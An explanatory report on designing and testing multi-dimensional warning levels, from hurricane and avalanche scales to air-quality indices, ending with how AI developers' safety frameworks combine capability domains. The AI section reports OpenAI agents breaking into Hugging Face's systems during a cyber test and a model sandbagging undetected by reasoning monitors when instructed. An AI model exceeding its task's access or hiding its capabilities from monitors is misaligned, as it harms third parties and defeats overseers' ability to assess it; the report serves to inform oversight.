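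Forecasters can also keep the dimensions separate in their own work and still give the public a level. Müller and colleagues describe a North American method for assessing avalanches that covers the type of problem, its location, and the likelihood and size of an avalanche. By design, the method does not assign a danger level. Forecasters use a separate danger scale for the public.

### The 2025 hurricane experiment

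The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale publishes both a combined category and a rating for each hazard. Mol and colleagues tested it on 4,000 people in US states along the Gulf and East coasts in the autumn of 2024. They had run a pilot with 401 people in August 2023 and registered their hypotheses before collecting the main data.

Each participant imagined living in "Home City" and read warnings for ten fictional hurricanes, in random order. Half got warnings with the Saffir-Simpson wind category and half got the new scale. Some participants in each half also saw a graphic, which made no significant difference to evacuation intentions. Everyone got the same forecasts of wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Under the new scale, each forecast also had a category in brackets, such as "31 inches of rain (Category 5)".

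After each warning, participants named the main hazard, with a bonus payment for correct answers. They then rated how likely they were to evacuate, from 1 (very likely to stay) to 5 (very likely to go), and ticked any measures they would take to protect their home. The last column converts the published test statistics into standard deviations, assuming equal groups:

| Outcome (average) | Wind scale | New scale | Difference |
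|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazards identified, out of 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 | +0.95 |
| Evacuation intention, four storms at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.18 |
| Evacuation intention, two storms in the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.32 |
| Storms for which people would use sandbags, out of the same four | 3.16 | 3.24 | +0.08 |

The new scale greatly improved hazard identification, but 3.7 out of 10 is still a poor score when the ratings are printed in the warning. The score is low partly because the researchers accepted only one answer for each storm, even though rain and surge tied for the highest rating in two of them, Lambda and Theta. More flexible marking doubled the overall average from 2.5 to 5, and the new scale still did better than the wind scale. The wind-scale group's score of 1.3 is also odd, since answering "wind" for every storm would have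 scored 2.

The effect on evacuation is much smaller. For the four storms that the wind scale understated most, the new scale raised the average intention to evacuate by 0.11 to 0.23 points (the 95% confidence interval). For the two storms with the same category on both scales, it lowered the intention by 0.32 to 0.48 points, although the researchers had predicted no difference.

People who named rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely to plan on sandbags, but the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Plans to protect windows hardly differed. The sandbag result may simply reflect that careful readers are better at both identifying the main hazard and choosing how to prepare for it.

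These results all come from asking people what they would do in fictional storms. Leaving home in a real storm costs money and depends on what the neighbours do, and a 16-minute survey can't reproduce either. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier British survey, conducted after a windstorm in 2017, in which people in amber areas perceived more risk than people in yellow areas but reported the same behaviour. Some of them may have misread the warning map, so the survey is only weak evidence that people can perceive more risk without acting differently. An increase of 0.2 points on a five-point scale could easily make no difference to what people do in a real storm.

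### The combined number or the hazard labels?

The new scale changed the overall category and added a label to each hazard, and no group saw only one of these changes. The labels probably helped people identify the main hazard more than the new category did, because an overall 5 looks the same whether rain or surge caused it. Dropping a headline category based only on wind may also have helped a little.

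The two storms with equal categories isolate the labels' effect on evacuation, because both groups saw the same overall number. For these storms, the labels made people less willing to leave. Mol and colleagues suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds alarming until a warning calls it "Category 2". The label may correct an exaggerated fear, but it may also falsely reassure people, since an 8-foot surge can flood houses near the shore. One of the two storms was a Category 3, and the researchers note that people often decide to leave at that level.

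For the four understated storms, the overall number and the worst hazard's label both rose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The number may matter, since several people in a survey about hurricanes Laura and Sally that the researchers cite said they typically evacuate only for category 3 and above. Focus groups offer some support for the labels. *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale* (Paxton, Collins and Myers, 2024) draws on them to propose separate ratings for wind, surge and rainfall.

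Two more groups would settle the question, one given the old wind category plus a label for each hazard, and one given the new overall category without labels. If the first group did as well as people who got the full new scale, agencies could keep the familiar wind category and just add the labels.

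## Testing a rule against records and outcomes

An experiment with fictional hurricanes can test how people read a warning, but not whether the rule behind it gives sensible levels. Designers can check the rule in four ways, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least data. Searching for reversals and varying the breakpoints require only the rule. Replaying past events also requires a record of measurements, and comparing levels with harm requires a record of deaths, injuries or damage as well.

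### Searching for reversals

A reversal is a pair of situations in which the worse one gets the lower alert level. If one situation is at least as bad as the other on every dimension and worse on at least one, it is indisputably worse, so a computer can find such reversals without human judgement. If the rule is a table, the computer only needs to compare neighbouring cells. For three dimensions with five categories each, that takes 300 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of cells would take 7,750.

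The main levels in the European avalanche matrix pass all 96 comparisons between neighbouring cells, but using the second levels in brackets can reverse the order. In the version that Müller and colleagues reproduce from 2022, size-2 avalanches in some places get 3 (2) if stability is very poor and 2 (3) if it is only poor. A forecaster who chose the bracketed level both times would publish a lower danger level for the less stable snow. The search should therefore include every choice that the rule leaves open.

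The test should also cover the whole calculation, from the raw measurements to the published level. With separate rainfall categories, a warning can be withdrawn as the forecast gets worse, even if the table is monotone. Missing readings are worth testing too. If a broken monitor caused Canada's health index to leave out ozone on the day that scored 7, the score would be 3 and the advice would change from "High" to "Low".

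Other pairs need human judgement, because each situation is worse in some respect. In the Sydney rainfall matrix, a forecast with a 69% chance of more than 100 mm, 39% of more than 150 mm and 9% of more than 200 mm gets a yellow warning. A forecast with a 10% chance of exceeding each amount gets an orange one. Most people would probably find the first more threatening. A designer can collect such pairs, hide the alert levels, and ask emergency managers which situation they would rather face.

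### Moving the breakpoints and weights

Few breakpoints or weights are certain, so the designer can vary each one across the range that informed people might defend and count how many cases change level. In the imaginary river town, residents considered a missed flood above 4 metres three times as bad as a false alarm, which put the warning threshold at 25%. If their answers had ranged from two to five times as bad, the threshold could lie anywhere from 33% down to 17%. Only forecasts in that range would get a different warning. If few forecasts from the past ten years fell there, the residents don't need to spend long debating the ratio.

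The choice of reference point can have a much bigger effect. *A New Global Air Quality Health Index* uses the World Health Organization's long-term guideline values to define a low-risk day. Applied to Cape Town, this index put 87% of days at moderate or high risk, strongly contradicting the official South African index. The argument for the stricter reference is that, without it, every day can be "green" even when the year's average is well above the guideline. But people can hardly change their plans on 87% of days, so a designer may want to put the long-term risk in a separate message.

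The inputs are also uncertain, especially if experts estimate them. In *The EAWS matrix, a look-up table* (2025), Techel, Müller and colleagues imagine two forecasters assessing identical avalanche conditions. The forecasters agree completely in half the cases and differ by one class on one input in the other half. If every cell in the table is equally common, their danger levels differ in 21% of all cases. That figure matches a count that includes steps beyond the edge of the table and assumes they leave the level unchanged. Without those steps it would be 29%, because 56 of the 96 pairs of neighbouring cells have different main levels and the forecasters choose different cells only half the time.

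Such calculations need a realistic estimate of how much forecasters disagree. Swiss data provide one, because several forecasters there prepare each forecast independently before comparing their assessments. Using a finer scale than the matrix, they chose the same sub-class in 55% of cases and were within two neighbouring sub-classes in 90%.

### Scoring forecasts against past events

A designer can test a rule by running it on stored measurements and looking at the alert levels it would have produced. In a thesis, Economou ran several air-quality indices on the same hourly readings from four Ontario cities and counted the hours each index rated as poor. Economou also compared all the indices at the hours when any one of them peaked, which is a quick way to find the cases that the rules treat most differently.

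If the inputs are forecasts, a bad warning can come from a bad rule, bad probability estimates, or a forecaster who ignored the rule. Taggart and Wilke devised two scores that measure the forecaster's performance. The scores are based on *decision points*, each combining one severity category with one probability threshold. The Sydney matrix has nine, such as whether the chance of more than 200 mm is at least 10%.

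At a decision point with threshold *p*, a false alarm gets a penalty of *p*, a miss gets a penalty of 1 − *p*, and a correct call gets none. These penalties make *p* the break-even probability, by the same reasoning that set the river town's thresholds. Forecasters therefore can't expect to gain by exaggerating a risk or playing it down, a property that statisticians call *consistency*.

The *risk matrix score* is a weighted sum of these penalties, and lower is better. In the Sydney example, the forecaster chose "likely" for more than 100 mm and "possible" for the two higher amounts, and 136 mm fell. With equal weights of 1, the forecast scores 0.3 in the first column for not reaching the 70% threshold and 0.1 in each of the others for reaching the 10% threshold, a total of 0.5. A forecast of "unlikely" in all three columns would have scored 1.8.

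The *warning score* counts only the decision points that can change the published level, and weights them by how much each change matters. For the river town, the suggested weights are 1 for the step from no warning to yellow, 3 for yellow to orange, and 10 for orange to red. The last step has the largest weight because a mistake there means needless evacuations or stranded residents.

### Six simulated forecasters

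Taggart and Wilke tried both scores on an invented warning service for hot days, with severity thresholds of 35, 37 and 40°C and probability thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%. Each day's maximum temperature was the sum of three random parts. A seasonal part averaged 20°C with a standard deviation of 10, and the parts for large weather systems and local weather had standard deviations of 5 and 2. Six imaginary forecasters worked through a million simulated days:

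| Forecaster | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the climate, so never warns | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |
| Knows the season, follows the rule | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| Knows the season and weather systems, follows the rule | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| Same knowledge, warns too readily (5%, 20%, 40%) | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
| Same knowledge, warns too rarely (20%, 40%, 60%) | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
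| Same knowledge, picks wrong cells of the right colour where possible | 0.2175 | 0.0333 |

The scores rank the forecasters correctly. The last forecaster gets a poor risk matrix score but a good warning score, because the public would have seen the same warnings.

Knowing about the weather systems cut the simulated forecasters' warning score by two thirds, while using the wrong thresholds raised it by only 5% or 6%. A million simulated days are enough to detect such a small effect, but a real service with a few dozen severe days probably couldn't detect it. In practice, the scores seem better suited to comparing forecasting systems than to identifying a forecaster who warns too often without saying so. The simulated forecasters also had ideal probabilities for the information they used, which no real forecaster has.

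### Tropical Cyclone Jasper

Taggart and Wilke's real example is the rain that Tropical Cyclone Jasper brought to north-eastern Queensland in December 2023. They used three forecasting systems to generate warnings for December 17, issued two days before, one day before and early that day, and scored them against readings from 177 rain gauges. The severity categories depended on how rare the rain was at each place. For Cairns, they began at 298, 357 and 415 mm in 24 hours.

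On the morning of December 17, the European weather centre's single high-resolution forecast gave Cairns 57 mm of rain, too little for a warning, but the city got 370 mm. The centre also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 51 forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Six of the 51 exceeded 415 mm, a chance of about 12% (15% after smoothing), which was enough for an orange warning.

The European ensemble had the best average score on all three issue dates. Until the day itself, the Australian weather bureau's ensemble of 18 forecasts had the same warning score as never warning, because no gauge lay inside its small warning area. The single forecast did badly on the final day because it gave high-confidence warnings for many gauges south-west of Cairns where the rain stayed below the lowest threshold. All three systems mostly missed the heavy rain further up the coast, between Port Douglas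 and Cooktown.

The ranking depended on the weights given to the nine decision points. With equal weights, the European ensemble scored better than the Australian one on the final day, and a policy of never warning scored better than the single forecast. Both results reversed when all the weight went to one decision point, whether the lowest severity category had at least a 10% chance. Taggart and Wilke therefore want services to set the weights before any evaluation and tell forecasters what the weights are. They present Jasper only as an illustration, since one storm can't show which system is better in general.

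Even a long run of good scores wouldn't show that the threshold for orange warnings is right, because the scores are calculated with the matrix already fixed. Scoring also requires an observation for every severity category, which is easy to get when rain gauges measure the hazard but hard when the category is "substantial disruption". The Met Office evaluates its impact-based warnings subjectively, and Taggart and Wilke report that a recent attempt at a more objective evaluation ran into difficulties.

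### The avalanche matrix in daily use

Avalanche services can't score their danger levels in this way, because nobody can measure the danger in a region, but they can check whether forecasters use the matrix consistently. In March 2026, Frank Techel, Müller and colleagues published the final version of their study of the matrix's first three winters. Twenty-six warning services had recorded the stability, frequency and avalanche size behind their forecasts, giving about 32,000 assessments for dry snow and 12,000 for wet or gliding snow. The researchers looked up each combination in the matrix and compared its main level with the level the service had issued.

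For dry snow, the median service departed from the matrix in 4% of cases. Sweden, Piedmont and Livigno departed from it in 10–21% of cases, and Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland in 36–39%. The median for wet and gliding snow was 7%.

The 4% figure is limited evidence for the matrix because most services had built it into their routine, so agreement may mean only that forecasters looked up the answer. They may even have adjusted the inputs to get the level they wanted, though Techel and colleagues call this speculation. The Swiss figure is more informative because Swiss forecasters judged the inputs and the danger level separately, without the matrix. They chose the matrix's main level in somewhat more than 60% of cases.

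Much of the disagreement was about two cells in the matrix. One describes poor stability in some places with size-2 avalanches, for which the matrix suggests 2 (3). Swiss forecasters issued a 3 in 57% of these cases, while the services in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino did so in 25%. In both groups, forecasters who placed the conditions nearer the dangerous edge of the cell were more likely to choose 3. This suggests that the two groups agree on what makes conditions worse but differ on where level 3 begins.

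The other cell combines very poor stability in some places with size-3 avalanches, and its suggested level is 3 (4). Services that often departed from the matrix used this cell for 25% of their level-4 forecasts, compared with 3% among services that followed the matrix closely.

For wet snow, the services disagreed about the inputs themselves. Wet and gliding avalanches usually start on their own, which is the definition of very poor stability. Bavarian forecasters chose that class in 92% of cases, but a few services never chose it. Bavaria's danger levels still matched the matrix 99% of the time, partly because its forecasters recorded smaller avalanches. At level 1, 93% of their wet-snow cases had size 1, compared with 37% in Switzerland and 13% in Tyrol. Changing cells in the matrix wouldn't solve this problem, because the services first have to agree on what the input classes mean.

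### Comparing air indices with deaths and hospital visits

Air pollution offers a better test, because cities record both the pollution and the deaths every day. We can also compare the American Air Quality Index (AQI), which takes the maximum, with Canadian-style health indices, which add up risks. The two can rank days quite differently. In Tianjin, China, their correlation was only 0.63 between 2018 and 2020, according to *Evaluation of the health risk using multi-pollutant air quality health index*.

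The indices have different scales, so researchers usually compare the increase in harm over each index's *interquartile range*, the difference between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Improved global air quality health index*, using data on 19.8 million deaths between 1998 and 2021 in 482 cities across 12 countries and territories. They used the first 70% of each city's record to estimate the risks and the last 30% to test the indices.

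A new index that estimates the effects of four pollutants together had the strongest association with deaths. Next came an index built from separate estimates for each pollutant, as in Canada, followed by the American, Chinese and European AQIs, in that order. Deaths rose almost in proportion to the new index, but they levelled off or fell at high values of the others. The American data covered only 1999 to 2006, so the result may not hold for American cities today.

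The health indices had an advantage in this comparison because Huang and colleagues fitted them to deaths in the same countries and then judged them by deaths, whereas the AQIs come from legal standards and official guidelines. Testing on later years prevents an index from scoring well by overfitting the earlier data, but doesn't remove that advantage. The indices also differ in both their conversion scales and their aggregation rules, so a cleaner test of adding against taking the maximum would convert every pollutant with the same health data and change only the rule.

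Evidence from California is more mixed. *Evaluating the U.S. Air Quality Index as a risk communication tool* (Cromar, Ghazipura et al., 2020) compared the AQI with 1.37 million emergency visits for respiratory illness there between 2012 and 2014. The AQI tracked these visits well from November to February, when an interquartile rise was associated with 4% more visits in the San Francisco Bay Area and the San Joaquin Valley, and 2% more in Southern California. PM2.5 almost entirely determined the AQI in those months, so taking the maximum across pollutants lost very little information.

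From March to October the results differed by region:

- In the Bay Area, the AQI still predicted a 2% rise in visits.
- In four counties around Los Angeles, the AQI predicted no rise (a risk ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.01). An index that added the risks of three pollutants predicted a 2% rise (1.01 to 1.03).
- In the San Joaquin Valley, neither the AQI nor any of the three pollutants predicted more visits.

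The Los Angeles result fits the criticism that a maximum ignores mixtures, since ozone, particles and nitrogen dioxide were each associated with more visits there. But Cromar and colleagues tried the additive index only after the AQI had failed in the region, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Choosing the place this way favours the new index. The San Joaquin result is a reason not to blame the rule too quickly, because no way of combining the pollutants is likely to help if none of them predicts harm on its own. Perhaps the monitors there didn't reflect the air people were breathing.

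A study of Tianjin from 2014 to 2017, *An Improved Air Health Index Based on Short-Term Cardiovascular Effects*, found no significant association between the AQI and years of life lost. Each additional point on a Canadian-style index was associated with 45 more years of life lost per day (95% confidence interval 21 to 69), which would be about 101 for an interquartile rise of 2.23 points. An interquartile rise in the study's own index was associated with 256 more (183 to 330), about 2.5 times as many.

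Together, these studies support the health indices, most clearly where several pollutants matter at once. They don't show that publishing a health index would save more lives, because they test how well an index tracks harm rather than how people respond to it. Behaviour can also distort the test. Cromar and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid outdoor activity after air-quality alerts. If people with asthma stay indoors on days with a high AQI, fewer of them go to hospital, so the AQI can look like a poor predictor because its warnings worked.

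### Hazards with no record of harm

Cities can compare pollution with deaths over thousands of days, but many warning systems almost never use their highest levels. Across all 26 avalanche services and three winters, the study's data contain only one forecast of level 5. One forecast can't show whether the matrix's cells for level 5 are right, even if the matrix performs well at levels 2 and 3.

A record without harm is also weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If a hazard has a 3% chance of causing harm in each case, the probability of seeing no harm in 100 independent cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hundred cases without harm are therefore barely compatible with a 3% risk per case, which would be far too high if the harm were a disaster. Precautions taken at high alert levels make the record even harder to interpret, because nobody knows what would have happened without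 them.

For such hazards, designers can still search for reversals and vary the breakpoints, since neither check needs a record of harm. They can replay near misses and invented cases, though the result depends on who invents the cases. They can also repeat the accidental experiment in Switzerland by asking a second team to set levels for the same cases without seeing the rule. If the team's levels differ from the rule's, either the team or the designers have probably overlooked something. Even if the levels match, both groups may have made the same mistake, particularly if everyone learned from the same few events.

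## How AI developers combine capability domains

AI developers set levels for attacks and accidents that they want to prevent and that have mostly never happened. They test each model in several *capability domains*, such as hacking and biological weapons. They also define *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that require specified safeguards once a model has them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic began with one overall level per model, and both have since dropped it:

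| Framework | What the developer determines | One overall level? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A level from low to critical in each of four categories | Yes, the highest |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Whether a model is High or Critical in each of three categories | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A safety level for the model | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Whether a model has crossed thresholds in each domain | No |
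| Anthropic, 2026 | Thresholds in each domain, plus risk reports covering all deployed models | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Whether a model has reached critical levels in each domain | No |

### OpenAI's 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated four categories of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The categories were cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act and acquire resources without close human direction. The framework defined each level in words. For example, persuasion was medium if a model could produce text roughly as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

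OpenAI committed to act when any one category rose. It reasoned that capabilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so acting on any one of them errs on the side of safety. An average could have hidden a sudden jump in hacking ability. Separate categories also let specialists design the tests for their own field, and let the company respond to a problem in one domain without taking more disruptive measures in every domain.

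Three commitments depended on the ratings:

- If any category reached high before safeguards, OpenAI would harden its security so that nobody could steal the model.
- It would deploy a model only if every category was at medium or below after safeguards.
- It would continue developing a model only if every category was at high or below after safeguards.

The first commitment uses the rating before safeguards because a thief could run a stolen model without them.

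Taking the maximum works only if each level calls for about the same action on every dimension, and these commitments largely met that condition. A high rating for either persuasion or CBRN blocked release. It's less clear that the two deserved the same response. A model rated high for persuasion if it could match someone able to change opinion across a country, while one way to rate high for CBRN was to help a person with basic scientific training create a weapon. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

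The definitions applied the same rule within each category. A model was rated critical in cybersecurity if it had either of two dangerous abilities, but low only if it met two conditions at once. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact, which a maximum can't reflect.

### GPT-4o's medium rating

In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text, medium overall solely because of its persuasion rating. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category.

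The persuasion rating came from a close result. OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve instances. OpenAI rated the model's voice low after a survey of more than 3,800 people, in which its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did and its conversations 65% as much as human ones. OpenAI thus took the highest rating twice, first across text and voice and then across the four categories.

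The model was well short of dangerous in the other categories. With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep itself running.

GPT-4o's overall rating of medium made no difference to what OpenAI had to do, since its rules allowed it to release and keep developing models rated low or medium. The rating was also uninformative, because 15 different combinations of the four category ratings are medium overall. GPT-4o was rated medium in only one category, but a model rated medium in all four would get the same overall rating. The system card did give the four ratings separately, so readers could see that persuasion was responsible.

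### The 2025 version

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, drops the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work, which is consistent with what happened with GPT-4o. The remaining levels are High, for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

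OpenAI now defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition applies to every domain, so the thresholds share a standard of harm, but crossing one may be more likely to lead to that harm than crossing another.

The framework tracks three categories and ties safeguards to each one's own threshold. These are the requirements at High:

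| Category | Ability that counts as High | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
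| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineering assistant | Security controls |

A *misaligned* model acts against its developers' intentions. At Critical, the guideline for all three categories is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The 2025 text contains no overall rating. One would be hard to use because "High overall" could mean a model that needs only security controls or one that needs all three kinds of protection. With separate levels, the requirements add up. A model at High in both biology and cybersecurity must meet every requirement in the first two rows, even if its self-improvement result is weak.

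OpenAI still has to make a single release decision for each model. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. Since the safeguards must be sufficient for every category at High, inadequate safeguards in one category can hold up the release. This resembles Europe's "one out, all out" rule for rivers, except that OpenAI's requirement concerns the adequacy of safeguards and the company publishes no combined grade.

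OpenAI replaced its old scorecard with Capabilities Reports, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated three new models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in self-improvement. The company described its safeguards as adapted to each model's "capability profile".

### Why old and new levels aren't comparable

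OpenAI's 2023 levels could describe a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions, and good safeguards could lower a rating from high to medium. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. A High or Critical rating now describes what the model can do, and safeguards don't change it. OpenAI can now release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient, whereas the old rules barred it from releasing a model that was still critical after safeguards.

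Some thresholds also changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions. In 2023, a model could be rated Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this for "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead, which a model could reach earlier. The biology threshold became harder to reach. In 2023, a model was Critical if it let anyone create a known weapon, but the 2025 definition omits that condition. As with EPA's new breakpoints for fine particles, a published level can change because its definition changed.

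OpenAI can also lower the safeguards for a category, even if the model and the threshold haven't changed, when another developer releases a model at High or Critical in that category without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

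OpenAI's largest change to the list of dimensions was removing persuasion. It argued that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but outside this framework. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research categories, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

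When the overall rating is the highest rating in any dimension, removing a dimension can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If persuasion had been left out, GPT-4o would have been rated low overall under the 2023 rule, even though the model would have been no safer.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". The blogger replies that society may well have to respond to AI persuasion, but that OpenAI is still responsible too, especially given the ability that its old framework called critical. This seems right at the critical level, because a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests could plausibly cause harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. The objection is weaker for a model like GPT-4o, which was about as persuasive as an ordinary article.

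### What one Critical rating set off

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had much less warning than in an imaginary case in the 2023 framework, where staff predict critical cyber capability six months ahead.

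OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, whereas British river officials wanted 95% confidence before they failed an element. OpenAI's approach will produce more false alarms, but waiting for that much confidence could do far more harm when a model might break into well-defended systems.

The single domain affected almost everything OpenAI did with the model. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whatever the task. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the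 activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

Some measures from the same weeks had another cause. OpenAI agents running a different cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't cleanly separate the effect of the threshold from that of the break-in.

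OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed the rating on September 1. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In a newer test with 20 recent flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

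OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* with the model on September 3, 2026. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any category, but its biological and chemical rating stayed at High, as Notebookcheck reported. A single overall rating of Critical would have hidden that difference and might have suggested that Astra could also create a new kind of biological weapon.

Astra's safeguards at release mostly targeted cyber misuse. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers, and trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with such requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to handle the remaining 8.5%. The monitoring can also pause long tasks that only look suspicious, so it affects users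 who have nothing to do with hacking.

### Errors that lower every score

Taking the maximum score across domains gives no protection when something lowers every domain's score at once. One possible cause is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI reports that when it instructed Astra to sandbag, monitors that read the model's written reasoning failed to detect it.

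That result shows that Astra can hold back, not that it did so in its own capability tests, where it did well enough at hacking to get a Critical rating. Still, a low rating is weaker evidence when the model can sandbag undetected. The 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category with no High or Critical threshold. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, the suggested response is to use a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true score.

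### A framework under revision

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition. The company wants a broader approach that covers all of training as well as release.

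OpenAI has a second, overlapping document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a rating in one doesn't automatically apply in the other.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave each model one AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Either condition was enough, so this was also a worst-dimension rule.

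Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, separated a model's abilities from the protection it needs, and "ASL-3" became the name of a set of safeguards. According to the policy's update history (Anthropic, 2026), reaching certain capability thresholds now required the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The security standard protects the model from theft, and the deployment standard limits what people can do with it.

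Deployment safeguards can target one domain. Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to stop misuse related to CBRN weapons, with filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Security can't be selective in this way, because anyone who steals a model gets all its abilities. The domain with the strictest security requirement therefore sets the security for the whole model, even when there is no overall level.

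Anthropic's first-year review also showed that it didn't test every domain equally well. The original policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal, but under a worst-dimension rule, a poorly tested domain can be the one that should have set the level.

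In March 2025 Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons, and split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Each had its own required safeguards. Two months later Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard kept its name, so readers couldn't tell from the label "ASL-3" that it had changed.

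On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research capability, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic took a precaution without firmly concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

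Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced roadmaps with detailed safety goals and *Risk Reports* that quantify the risk from all the models the company has deployed. A Risk Report covers several models together, whereas the 2023 level summarised several abilities of one model. It can therefore capture a risk that grows as more models come into use, which a separate level for each model would miss.

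Anthropic still sets thresholds for particular domains. Version 3.1, from April, clarified the threshold for AI research, which involves fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, but some readers had thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity. The two could differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Version 3.3, from May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat Anthropic is worried about.

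Anthropic gives general reasons for these changes. It wants its rules to be proportional to the risk and open to revision, and it concluded from the first year that they needed more flexibility. But outsiders have more to keep track of, since the policy went through four versions between February and May 2026.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has set thresholds separately for each domain since it was first published in May 2024. To set these thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, the company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm in a domain and then identifies the minimum ability it would need to do so. Tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

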